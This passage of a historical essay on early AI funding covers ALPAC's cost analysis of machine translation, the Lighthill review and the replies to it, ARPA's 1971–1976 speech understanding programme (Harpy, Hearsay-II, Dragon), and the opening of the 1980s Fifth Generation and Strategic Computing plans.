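|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine output corrected by people | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators using computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
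| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Uncorrected machine output | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |

Uncorrected output was by far the cheapest, but it took longer to read. ALPAC therefore subtracted the cost of the readers' extra time from the saving. The Joint Publications Research Service charged the equivalent of $21.60 for 1,000 Russian words, and the machine cost $7.63. An analyst's time cost $10 an hour, and reading took 0.16 hours instead of 0.08. With *N* readers, the saving per 1,000 words is

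21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × *N* × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80*N* dollars.

The machine saves money only if a translation has 17 or fewer readers. One agency told the committee that it made 175 copies of most translations, which would mean a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words.

The result depends heavily on reading speed. ALPAC assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, but it cited a study in which readers were only 21% slower. With that figure, the extra time costs about 17 cents a reader and the break-even point rises to 83 readers. The machine would then be cheaper if people read fewer than half of the 175 copies, although the same study found that readers understood less of the machine output. Cheaper computers would have made less difference. Under ALPAC's other assumptions, a free machine would have raised the break-even point only from 17 readers to 27.

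John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, measured translation quality in an experiment that Hutchins (1996) considers as influential as the report. He used three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book on machines and thought. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing which translations came from a machine. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so someone could make a demonstration look good by choosing the right sentences.

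ALPAC concluded that no machine had yet translated general scientific text into useful English without human help, and none was likely to do so soon. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, and the result cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary translation. The Air Force's system had the same problem, and took an average of 109 days per document.

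The committee wanted sponsors to keep supporting the computer study of language as a science, without expecting practical translation from it, and to pay for practical improvements such as better aids for human translators. In a West German experiment, translators using ordinary dictionaries took on average 66% longer than those with a computer-made list of the technical terms in their text. Pierce later suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on four or five centres of language research. An academy official explained that people feared the report, read on its own, might end support for that research too.

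### Objections to ALPAC

Most of the translation projects lost their funding, but Pangeanic's *ALPAC report* notes that work continued at Wayne State University, among other places. One textbook that Muehlhauser quotes therefore overstates the cuts slightly when it says that the US government cancelled all of the funding. Nelson (1967) thought the 1966 report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower", and listed the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions with projects.

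Hutchins criticises ALPAC for comparing machine translations from 1954 with later ones. ALPAC printed examples of both and noted that the earlier ones were easier to read, which suggested that ten years of research had made translation worse. But the 1954 program handled only sentences its makers had prepared, while the later programs had to translate an article on space biology. The objection is sound, although ALPAC did describe the early examples as simple or selected text and called them "deceptively encouraging".

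A more serious problem is that the committee mainly considered the needs of American agencies reading Russian, which had plenty of translators. The European Coal and Steel Community already had four official languages, and therefore 12 directions of translation. In 1976 the European Commission bought Systran, a machine translation system developed by Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project. The following year, a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts into French. These systems were useful because their users accepted rough drafts or needed only a narrow range of sentences. They don't contradict ALPAC's finding about general scientific text, but they show that the committee's cost comparison did not apply everywhere.

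### Lighthill's review

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, also wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10, which could run the programs that American laboratories were writing. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brian Flowers, the council's head, asked for an outside opinion. He chose Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow who held Isaac Newton's old professorship at Cambridge and had never worked on AI.

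Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, published it together with four replies. Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines for practical jobs, such as reading print, translating or working out chemical structures.
- **C, computer studies of the central nervous system:** models that psychologists and biologists could compare with experiments.
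- **B, building robots:** programs and machines that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. Lighthill included chess programs and programs that moved imaginary blocks. He also called this the "bridge" between the other two.

He found some respectable work in A and C, though less than people had hoped for. He thought B had failed, and since only B connected the other two, he doubted that AI was a single subject. He expected automation to move closer to engineering over the next 25 years, and brain models to move closer to psychology and biology.

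Lighthill compared what researchers had achieved with what they had predicted. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He also compared AI with ordinary engineering, such as an automatic landing system for aircraft that a British firm had built using conventional control methods. Regulators had certified the system after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million.

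Lighthill's main technical explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to group the facts in a program's store of knowledge grows much faster than the number of facts. A hundred facts can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, while ten thousand can form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. A program that has to check such groups soon runs out of time.

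Heuristics reduce the search, but Lighthill pointed out that people had supplied them. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and he credited this mostly to the programmers who had written the rules for judging a position. He praised DENDRAL for the detailed chemistry that people had put into it. In his view, programs worked when they contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, and general-purpose programs did not work.

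The hardest case for Lighthill was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd had recently written at MIT. It held typed conversations about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, carried out instructions and asked about ambiguous ones. Lighthill admired it and discussed it in a postscript, but noted that it needed a large computer and was still slow, even though its world was tiny. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a much larger world. He was right about SHRDLU, which nobody extended very far.

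### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the B in Lighthill's scheme should stand for basic research, which aimed to find general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not they had a practical use or matched how the brain worked. He thought most of the new ideas and programming languages in the other two categories had come from this work. He also argued that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that nobody could yet tell how far good heuristics would overcome it. McCarthy and his colleagues had described the problem in their 1955 Dartmouth proposal.

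Lighthill had also suggested, tentatively, that some men build robots because they can't give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work. But he thought much of British AI was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum immediately. He wanted the council to support any individual of real ability for five to seven years and provide a PDP-10 computer.

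Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels. Aircraft design and the study of birds are linked by the theory of aerodynamics, not by the building of wind tunnels. AI likewise needed a theory of intelligence, and robots were equipment for testing it. The comparison is a good answer to Lighthill's label. But Michie admitted that the theory was still primitive, so he was asking the council to pay for a science that hardly existed yet. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans or asked to see the Edinburgh robot when he visited.

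The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him and denied that AI research had produced all the programming methods Sutherland credited to it. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a harmful label because it encouraged sponsors to accept or reject a very mixed group of projects together. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, thought the main value of AI was helping to explain human thought. A psychologist who writes a theory as a program has to be precise, and running the program quickly exposes the theory's faults.

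McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out the subject AI researchers thought they were studying, which was how problem solving works in general. He also conceded that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and reported it without studying which part of the program was responsible.

In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, for a BBC television programme on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Edinburgh's robot, Freddy, could by then pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them. This was impressive for 1973, but it didn't settle the argument, because Freddy could assemble only objects that people had taught it about.

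The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and sponsors. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used it as the basis for ending support at all but two universities. The next large British effort was the Alvey programme in the 1980s. The report did much less damage elsewhere. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, thought the promise of applications kept overall funding steady in the 1970s.

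### Agar's interpretation

Lighthill presented his survey as an independent outsider's view. The historian Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) treats it as part of a wider argument about how research should relate to practical problems. Agar argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to such problems. He also found that the council had indicated to Lighthill early on what it expected. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this "quite a strong steer" and links it to the council's worries about cost.

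The government was then changing how it paid for science. In 1971 Lord Rothschild, a zoologist who headed a government policy unit, had proposed that departments act as customers and order the applied research they needed. On this principle, category A could find customers in industry and category C served psychology and biology, but category B had no customers except other AI researchers. Someone with Lighthill's views was therefore likely to think category B the weakest before looking at any results. Polanyi would have objected that scientists themselves are the best judges of such work.

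Agar's evidence weakens the report's claim to independence, but it doesn't make the criticisms wrong. Sutherland and Needham had their own views, and both accepted much of what Lighthill wrote. The steering matters more for the conclusion that the council should favour A and C, because that was a judgement about what science is for.

### Late or impossible

ALPAC produced much better evidence than Lighthill. Its members measured reading times, costs and intelligibility, and compared machines with the human translators that an agency could hire. Lighthill relied on reading and conversation, and gave few figures. He also had a harder job, because basic research has no market price and he had no agreed test for it.

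Neither review could show whether a missing result was late or impossible. Dostert's forecast was seven to nine years overdue by 1966, which was consistent with good translation being ten years away, fifty years away or unattainable. To estimate the rate of progress, ALPAC would have needed scores for earlier programs on the same passages, but Carroll tested each translation only once. Even a long period without improvement would not have proved the goal impossible. Samuel's checkers program, for example, stopped improving until he adopted a new method.

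ALPAC recognised this limit. It thought sudden success very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out. It quoted Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the necessary knowledge. Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. A sponsor could reasonably stop funding the work on such advice, because it only has to decide whether the next few years of research are worth the money.

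ALPAC's short-term judgement was correct. Good automatic translation of general text took about another half century, and came from neural networks that learned from huge collections of translated documents. People now read their uncorrected output every day. In ALPAC's formula, the extra reading time has nearly disappeared and the machine costs almost nothing, so machine translation saves money regardless of the number of readers. The committee had hoped that a deeper scientific knowledge of language would eventually help machines translate, but the successful systems use few rules from linguists.

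Lighthill's record is more mixed. He reported that researchers had generally concluded that no highly general learning system would arrive in the twentieth century, and none did. He thought machine reading of handwriting was completely out of reach, but the US Postal Service was using machines to read handwritten addresses by the late 1990s. His forecast that AI would break up was fairly accurate for the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers in vision, speech and robotics largely worked apart. They have since come back together because the same kinds of neural network work well on text, images and sound. His central finding, that programs succeed only when people give them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, was true of programs in 1972 but is now false. One language model can translate Russian, discuss a scene and write a program without hand-written rules for any of these tasks.

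## The five-year speech understanding plan, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 ARPA started a programme with an agreed measure of success, which the research reviewed by ALPAC and Lighthill had lacked. ARPA gave several laboratories five years to build a computer system that understood spoken sentences, and fixed the vocabulary, error rate and computing power in advance. One system met the target on time. This is the best evidence from the period that a sponsor could schedule progress in AI.

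### From funding people to funding goals

In the 1960s ARPA's computing office mostly picked strong research groups and let them choose their own problems. Newell recalled in 1984, as quoted by the National Research Council, that the money let Carnegie build up computing research "in whatever fashion we thought best". This changed after Lawrence Roberts became head of the office in 1969. He set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, so ARPA had to justify the work to the Defense Department and to Congress. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department to research of direct military use. This added to the pressure to justify the work, although the main AI laboratories lost little money.

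John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, attacked speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, he compared its appeal to sponsors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He expected recognisers to remain very limited unless they understood a language almost as well as a native speaker. A National Academy of Sciences committee under Pierce also advised against the programme, and Roberts recalled him saying that nobody could make a computer understand human speech.

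Roberts thought the benefits would justify the risk, because speaking is much faster than typing and leaves the hands free. A later experiment supported him. Pairs of people solved problems together using various combinations of voice, video, handwriting and typing, and every combination with voice was faster than every combination without it.

### The 1971 specification

Roberts asked a group of specialists whether they could build the system he wanted within three years. Newell chaired the group, and its members included Licklider and Bill Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). Woods described their answer at a workshop four years later. According to Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), they said they couldn't do it at all, but that with five years and reasonable objectives there was a good chance of success.

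| | Roberts's request | The group's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words, slightly selected |
| Speakers | Anyone | Many cooperative speakers of General American, with slight tuning for each |
| Sound | Noisy, over a telephone | A quiet room and a good microphone |
| Language | Not restricted | A highly artificial syntax and a highly constrained task |
| Errors | No figure in these accounts | Under 10% semantic error |
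| Speed | Real time | A few times real time on a machine running 100 million instructions a second |
| Date | 1973 | 1976 |

The system had to accept connected speech, in which words run together. Earlier programs had mostly recognised single words separated by pauses. A *semantic error* is a misunderstanding that would make the system do the wrong thing. If someone asks for "the papers by Newell" and the program recognises this as "all papers by Newell", it gets a word wrong but may still retrieve the right list.

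The study group's report gave the final version "a reasonable chance of success", and the specification itself gave it only a moderate chance. Both estimates were more cautious than Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions, although Newell had a hand in all of them. The plan was still bold. Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon and had served on the study group, wrote in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that researchers in 1971 had almost no experience with connected speech.

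ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, or $15 million, and Roberts intended to follow this with another five-year project. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Four other laboratories contributed specialist work, for example on phonetics.

An early experiment showed that the programs would need to use a known vocabulary and knowledge of what people were likely to say, because the sound alone was not enough. People skilled at reading spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound, tried to identify the individual speech sounds in recorded sentences. They got about 25% wrong, even when they could name several possibilities for each sound. Then they used a computer to look up which words in the vocabulary fitted their partial descriptions, and chose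 the words that made sense together. They identified 96% of the words this way, and nearly all the remaining mistakes were confusions between "a" and "the".

### Hearsay-I and Dragon

Reddy's group built a series of systems that it expected to throw away, instead of trying to design the final system at the start. Each system ignored some parts of the problem so that the group could study others.

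The group demonstrated Hearsay-I in June 1972. Separate modules handled sounds, grammar and meaning, and communicated by reading and writing guesses in a shared store called a *blackboard*. The program always extended its most promising guess first. In one task people spoke chess moves, and the meaning module rejected any move that made no sense on the current board. Hearsay-I misrecognised 21% of the chess sentences and 69% of sentences across a wider range of tasks.

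James Baker, a graduate student, took a different approach in Dragon, which he first demonstrated in April 1974. Dragon came from the same work as his thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975). Baker put the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations into one network instead of separate modules. Every route through the network from start to finish was a permitted sentence, and the program calculated which route was most likely to have produced the recorded sound.

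This sounds hopeless because of the combinatorial explosion. If a sentence has seven places and any of ten words can fill each one, there are

10⁷, or ten million,

possible sentences. But the network needs only 70 word positions. Suppose the program has reached the third place, and ten different routes lead to the word "papers" there. Whatever comes next will add the same amount to the score of all ten, so only the best of them can be part of the best sentence, and the program can forget the other nine. At each place after the first it therefore compares only 10 × 10 = 100 links, and the whole search takes

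10 + 6 × 100 = 610 steps.

Bellman had developed this method, dynamic programming, in the 1950s. It finds the best route through the network without trying every route, provided that the possible next steps depend only on the current position.

Dragon had a sentence error rate of 51% over a wide range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but it was about five to ten times slower because it kept every position under consideration.

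### Harpy's network and beam search

Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student of Reddy's, studied which design choices had made the two systems work and combined them in Harpy. It kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one position to the next. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe how a separate program compiled the network before anyone spoke:

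1. It turned the grammar into a network of words, in which each word led to the words that could follow it.
2. It replaced each word with a small network of the sounds that make it up, including alternative pronunciations.
3. It applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet.

Harpy divided speech into short segments and moved through the network one segment at a time. After each segment, it dropped every route whose score fell too far below the best so far. This method is called *beam search*, and the permitted gap is the width of the beam.

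Suppose, as a simplified example, that each word is one segment and the language allows only "show me", "send them" and "drop it". A speaker says "send them", and the beam is 3 points wide.

| Segment | Route | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | show | 7 | Kept |
| 1 | send | 6 | Kept |
| 1 | drop | 2 | Dropped, 5 points below the best |
| 2 | show me | 7 + 3 = 10 | Dropped, 4 points below the best |
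| 2 | send them | 6 + 8 = 14 | Kept |

The first word was unclear and sounded slightly more like "show". A program that kept only its best guess would have chosen wrongly. Beam search also kept "send", which the second word then showed to be correct. If "send had scored only 3 points, the program would have dropped it and could not have recovered it, so beam search is a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the best route. The amount of work varies with the difficulty, because more routes survive when the sound is unclear.

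Compiling the network for the final task took 13 hours on a large computer. The network had 15,000 positions, and Harpy typically had to match only about 450 of them (3%).

### Hearsay-II

Hearsay-II, not Harpy, had been the group's major effort over the previous three years, according to Reddy. Its designers thought that a single network could not hold every kind of knowledge a listener uses, so they kept Hearsay-I's blackboard and made it more general. Independent programs monitored the blackboard for guesses about sounds, syllables, words or phrases, and added or changed guesses whenever they could.

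Hearsay-II could start partway through a sentence. It looked for short sequences of words that it rated as fairly likely to be correct, called islands, and worked outwards from them. For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", it first built "and Feldman" at the end of the sentence and "are" at the beginning. It extended "and Feldman" to "Feigenbaum and Feldman", tried several words in front of that, chose "by", and then found that "any" joined the two parts into a complete question. It kept looking for a better sentence before accepting this one.

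The method had to work with very unreliable evidence. The program's first pass through the sound found only about 75% of the words spoken, and on average it ranked each correct word between fourth and fifth among about twenty competing words. In one experiment, starting from islands gave a 33% error rate, against 53% when the program worked from left to right.

### The results of September 1976

Harpy was ready for the final task on 13 August 1976, about six weeks before the demonstration. In this task, users asked for documents from a collection of papers, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Erman and colleagues reprint the official results for the four systems that took part. The last column shows how many million instructions each system needed per second of speech. The target was about 300, or three times real time on the specified machine.

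| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Semantic error | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 1 man | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 men | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | 54 | 1 man | 76% | 92 |

SRI's system is missing because it ran only with a simulated word recogniser. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), a summary by the programme's steering committee, gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91%. The two Harpy figures are consistent if about 4% of its sentences contained a wrong word that did not change the result.

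Harpy needed less than a tenth of the computing that the planners had allowed. Its computer was also about 300 times slower than the one in the specification, at 0.35 million instructions a second, so it took 80 times as long as the speaker did:

80 × 0.35 = 28 million instructions for each second of speech.

A user who spoke for three seconds would have waited four minutes. Carnegie Mellon put the cost at about $5 a sentence.

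Reports of Hearsay-II's error rate differ because they come from different tests. The official results for September 1976 were 9% with the simple grammar that Harpy also used and 26% with a more complex one. Reddy gives 16% and 26%, from about 100 sentences that the group had also used to train the system. A third test, at the end of 1976, used 23 new sentences and again gave 9%.

If the 9% figures are right, Hearsay-II also stayed under the 10% error limit, at least with the simple grammar. But it misunderstood only two of 23 sentences, and a system with a true error rate of 15% would make two mistakes or fewer nearly a third of the time. Harpy misunderstood about nine of 184 sentences, and a system with a true error rate of 10% would do that well only about once in 100 tests. Hearsay-II was also tested with only one speaker, although the specification called for many. Harpy is therefore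 the only system that clearly met the specification.

Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, suggest three main reasons why Harpy did better. It was fast enough to keep considering doubtful interpretations for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for how sounds change between words, which Hearsay-II could have used too. Its designers settled its structure earlier and had more time to test and adjust it, whereas the Hearsay-II team assembled their final version only in August 1976. The second and third reasons have little to do with the principle behind either design, so the result is stronger evidence that the target could be met than that Harpy's design was better.

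### Was the target too easy?

The most common objection is that Harpy succeeded because it had so little to choose from. At any point in a sentence its grammar allowed an average of 33 next words, while BBN's travel-planning task allowed 196. For a seven-word sentence, that gives very roughly

33⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ and 196⁷ ≈ 10¹⁶

possibilities, so BBN's system had some 260,000 times as many sentences to tell apart. Its 56% error rate does not show that it was eleven times worse than Harpy.

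An experiment with Hearsay-II supports the objection. The group tested the same 34 sentences with different vocabularies and grammars. With 250 words and the tightest grammar, the system misunderstood two sentences. It misunderstood four when the vocabulary was four times as large, and seven with only 250 words but a looser grammar. The numbers are small, but grammar seems to have mattered at least as much as vocabulary. In 1983 Lalit Bahl, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer of IBM called vocabulary size on its own "practically useless as a measure of difficulty".

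The other concessions also helped. When people read strings of digits to Harpy, it got 2% of the words wrong after tuning for each speaker. The error rate was 7% over 20 speakers without that tuning, and it rose to as much as 11% over the telephone.

Harpy's designers were within the rules in using an artificial language, which the study group had openly allowed in 1971 because it thought nobody could manage more in five years. But the group's specification included no figure for how constrained the language should be, and each contractor chose its own task. Two teams could therefore both claim to work with 1,000 words while attempting problems of very different difficulty.

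Success with 33 choices at each step also did not guarantee success with natural speech. Harpy's network grew quickly as the language became richer, and its designers had to find ingenious ways to fit in each new kind of knowledge. Reddy admitted that the method did not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, though he thought the group could overcome this by keeping most of the network on disk. Taking Harpy as proof that ordinary conversation was close would have been an example of the first-step fallacy. The study group had avoided that mistake by promising only what the specification described.

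### Specifications and science

Reddy proudly counted the programme among the rare cases in AI where a five-year prediction had come true "on time and within budget". It was more than a prediction, since ARPA had paid people to make it come true, but none of the dated forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s has such a clear record.

It is harder to settle whether building to a specification produces scientific understanding. *Speech Understanding and AI/AI and Speech Understanding* (Walker, Erman and colleagues, 1977) was a conference panel on what the programme meant for AI. The panel included Newell, Woods and Nils Nilsson, and one of its topics was how to organise research on complex systems that combine many sources of knowledge. The Hearsay-II team reported that it was difficult to determine exactly why Harpy was more accurate, which shows a weakness of working to a specification. Teams are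 rewarded for reaching the specified error rate, not for finding out which part of the system was responsible. McCarthy had criticised AI research in general for the same failing in his review of Lighthill.

Newell found scientific value in the results. By 1980 he had analysed Harpy as a possible model of how people understand speech, and Erman and colleagues considered his analysis speculative but thorough. Another researcher used Harpy's structure to interpret images. Hearsay-II had lost to Harpy, but its blackboard spread further, to programs that combined signals from several sensors or worked out the structure of proteins from X-ray data.

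The study group under Newell had also set conditions for such a programme. It wanted several technical communities to take part, and it wanted complete systems, since a component that works well alone may fail when combined with others. It also asked for high-quality public data, without which nobody could understand the contractors' claims. ARPA met the first two conditions but largely failed to meet the third, because the teams used different tasks, speakers and recording conditions, and only the two Carnegie Mellon systems were given the same test.

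### A planned result from an unplanned method

The planners specified what the system should do and left the contractors to decide how. This turned out to be wise, because the study group had not singled out a precompiled network with beam search, and the idea came from two students in a laboratory that was working mainly on something else. One history quoted by the National Research Council describes Baker's statistical approach as "out of step with the mainstream" of AI at Carnegie Mellon.

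Reddy explained why choosing a method in advance would have been difficult. A designer had to make between 10 and 15 major decisions, such as how to represent words and how to search, and had at least three options for each. Ten decisions with four options already give

4¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

designs, and Reddy estimated between one million and 100 million. Nobody could judge one choice separately from the others, because a search method that suits one representation may be useless with another. The group dealt with this rather as Harpy dealt with speech. It kept a few promising designs alive at the same time, improved the weakest part of each, and dropped a design only after seeing how a complete system performed.

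Paying for several systems also made the plan less risky. If each of four teams had a one in four chance of meeting the target, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

The odds are invented, and the two Carnegie Mellon systems shared some components, but the principle is the same as with Shannon's oil wells. A sponsor may be able to plan a result fairly reliably even when each project will probably fail, provided it pays for the failures too and chooses a target that more than one method might reach.

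This kind of planning fits Polanyi's view of science better than he might have expected. ARPA chose the problem and the date, but researchers in each laboratory watched one another's results and picked their own next steps. It also fits Popper's argument, since nobody had to describe Harpy in 1971 to predict that some system would recognise 1,000 words by 1976. The study group's estimate depended on the judgement of people who had worked on speech and language, and on their freedom to reduce the goal until they thought five years would be enough, so Roberts could not have obtained an equally reliable estimate by insisting on 10,000 words.

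### Why ARPA did not continue

ARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not fund the second five years, partly because of a dispute over the tests. The specification set a target error rate, but nobody had worked out in advance exactly how to measure it, and some researchers and ARPA managers believed the programme had failed. Licklider disagreed. He said the project had "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device that people could see working. The system took minutes to answer one sentence, so even a low error rate was unlikely to impress visitors.

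Money was already short ten months before the demonstration. At the workshop in November 1975, ARPA's programme manager, David Carlstrom, told contractors that funding was reaching "a very strained point". He expected the programme to end within a year and thought ARPA would struggle to keep paying at the same level. The agency was moving towards research with a direct military mission, partly in response to an American panel that had raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. The dispute over the tests may have made the decision easier, but it can't have been the only cause.

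The AI researcher Mark Stefik later described the case as a warning against imposing short-term goals on an immature field. His point applies better to the sponsor's reaction than to the research. The goals focused the work and made it possible to see which system had succeeded, but they also encouraged managers to treat a research prototype as a disappointing product.

Work on speech continued, whereas work on machine translation had collapsed after ALPAC. At a conference in December 1977, the Navy's Mike Curran reported that government and industry were spending more on voice technology despite the end of ARPA's programme, though the money was moving from basic research to development. His remarks appear in NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977). IBM continued with statistical methods, and James Baker and his wife Janet worked there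 for several years before founding Dragon Systems in 1982. ARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

In July 1997 Dragon Systems released a program for personal computers that took dictation in continuous speech. Its vocabulary of 23,000 words was more than twice the size Roberts had first asked for.

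## The ten-year programmes of the 1980s

ARPA's speech plan had a narrow target, and several teams tried different ways of meeting it. In the early 1980s sponsors began much broader plans, which aimed to achieve machine intelligence in general in roughly ten years. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, DARPA started Strategic Computing in 1983, and a research consortium of American companies started Cyc in 1984. The planners disagreed about what AI lacked, so they funded very different work.

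| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Cyc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Computers that reason from stored knowledge and converse with people | Machines that see, hear, speak and plan, with three military applications | A program with enough common sense to learn by reading |
| Planned date | About 1992 | 1993 | Mid-1990s |
| Missing piece, according to the planners | A language based on logic, and parallel computers to run it fast | Simultaneous progress in chips, computers and AI software | Hundreds of thousands of everyday facts |
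| Cost | ¥54 billion, or about $417 million | $1 billion | About $200 million over 40 years |

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The ministry presented its plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then ever denser chips. The planners wanted the fifth generation to answer questions from large stores of knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and translate between languages using a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

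The ministry set up a central institute, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), to run the work. In ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the researchers described logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing, and explained that they had chosen logic programming as the language for it. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer works out which ones to use. For example:

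- Ann is a parent of Bob.
- Bob is a parent of Carol.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

If someone asks for Ann's grandchildren, the computer finds the rule about grandparents, looks for a child of Ann, finds Bob, looks for a child of Bob, and answers "Carol". Each of these steps is roughly one *logical inference*. If Ann had four children, four processors could each search for the children of one of them, so logic seemed well suited to parallel computers.

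The Japanese planners aimed for between 100 million and one billion inferences a second. DARPA, in a 1983 plan that Roland and Shiman (2002) describe in *Strategic Computing*, put the speed of existing logic machines at 10,000. The Japanese machines eventually reached about 150 million, which was within the planned range and 15,000 times the DARPA figure. But because of the combinatorial explosion, this gain adds only about four steps to a search with ten choices at each step. The theory therefore depended on stored knowledge to keep searches short, and people still had to supply that knowledge.

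The project's planning was more flexible than its reputation suggests. The planners divided the work into three stages and set the details and budget of each only when they had the results of the one before, much as Bernal had recommended in 1939. The project began with ordinary sequential machines, moved to parallel machines in the middle stage, and spent the last stage on software and applications. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, the project lasted 11 years and produced five models of parallel inference machine. One had 512 processors and another 256. The institute also wrote an operating system for the machines and a parallel logic language, KL1.

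Few people outside the project used any of this. The researchers built programs for legal reasoning and genetics, but these remained demonstrations, and the computer manufacturers that had lent their engineers did not gain many customers. KL1 was unfamiliar to most programmers. Unlike programs in ordinary logic languages, a KL1 program could not go back and try another rule once it had chosen one, so programmers had to write that kind of search themselves. Meanwhile, general-purpose workstations were getting faster and cheaper every year. ICOT reported that parallel processing made programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. This was an achievement in parallel programming, but a customer would have wanted a comparison with an ordinary computer of the same price.

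The project's defenders can fairly say that it met its technical targets and trained people. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) counted around 100 young engineers on the project, and about 500 more people worked on it at companies in its tenth year. A follow-on project then adapted the software to ordinary computers. This defence is strongest if the goal was a parallel logic computer, and much weaker if it was the goal that attracted attention in 1981, a machine that could understand speech and translate well. Inferences per second measure only the speed of a component, and the planners had no evidence that enough speed would produce those abilities. Roland and Shiman credit the project with a significant contribution to Japanese computing, but conclude that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade.

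### Responses in Britain and the United States

The Japanese announcement helped researchers elsewhere get money. In Britain, a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme, and in 1983 the government began one worth £350 million over five years, of which industry paid £150 million. The Alvey programme supported joint projects between companies and universities in chips, software, human–computer interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The last term avoided "artificial intelligence", which the Lighthill report had made unwelcome. Nobody could judge the programme by one result because it did not aim to build a single machine.

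Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, did not consider the Fifth Generation project a major threat. He thought its main purpose was to translate Japanese, and that its researchers had chosen a poor technical path. But the project alarmed American politicians, and he found it very useful in persuading Congress to pay for American research. The Japanese project eventually cost less than half as much as DARPA's response to it.

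### Kahn and Cooper's plan

Strategic Computing began with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances, and that DARPA should develop them together. He drew the plan as a pyramid, with shared equipment and services for researchers at the bottom. Above these came chips, then new computer designs, then AI capabilities such as vision, speech and expert systems. He expected better chips to make faster computers possible, which would then run better AI.

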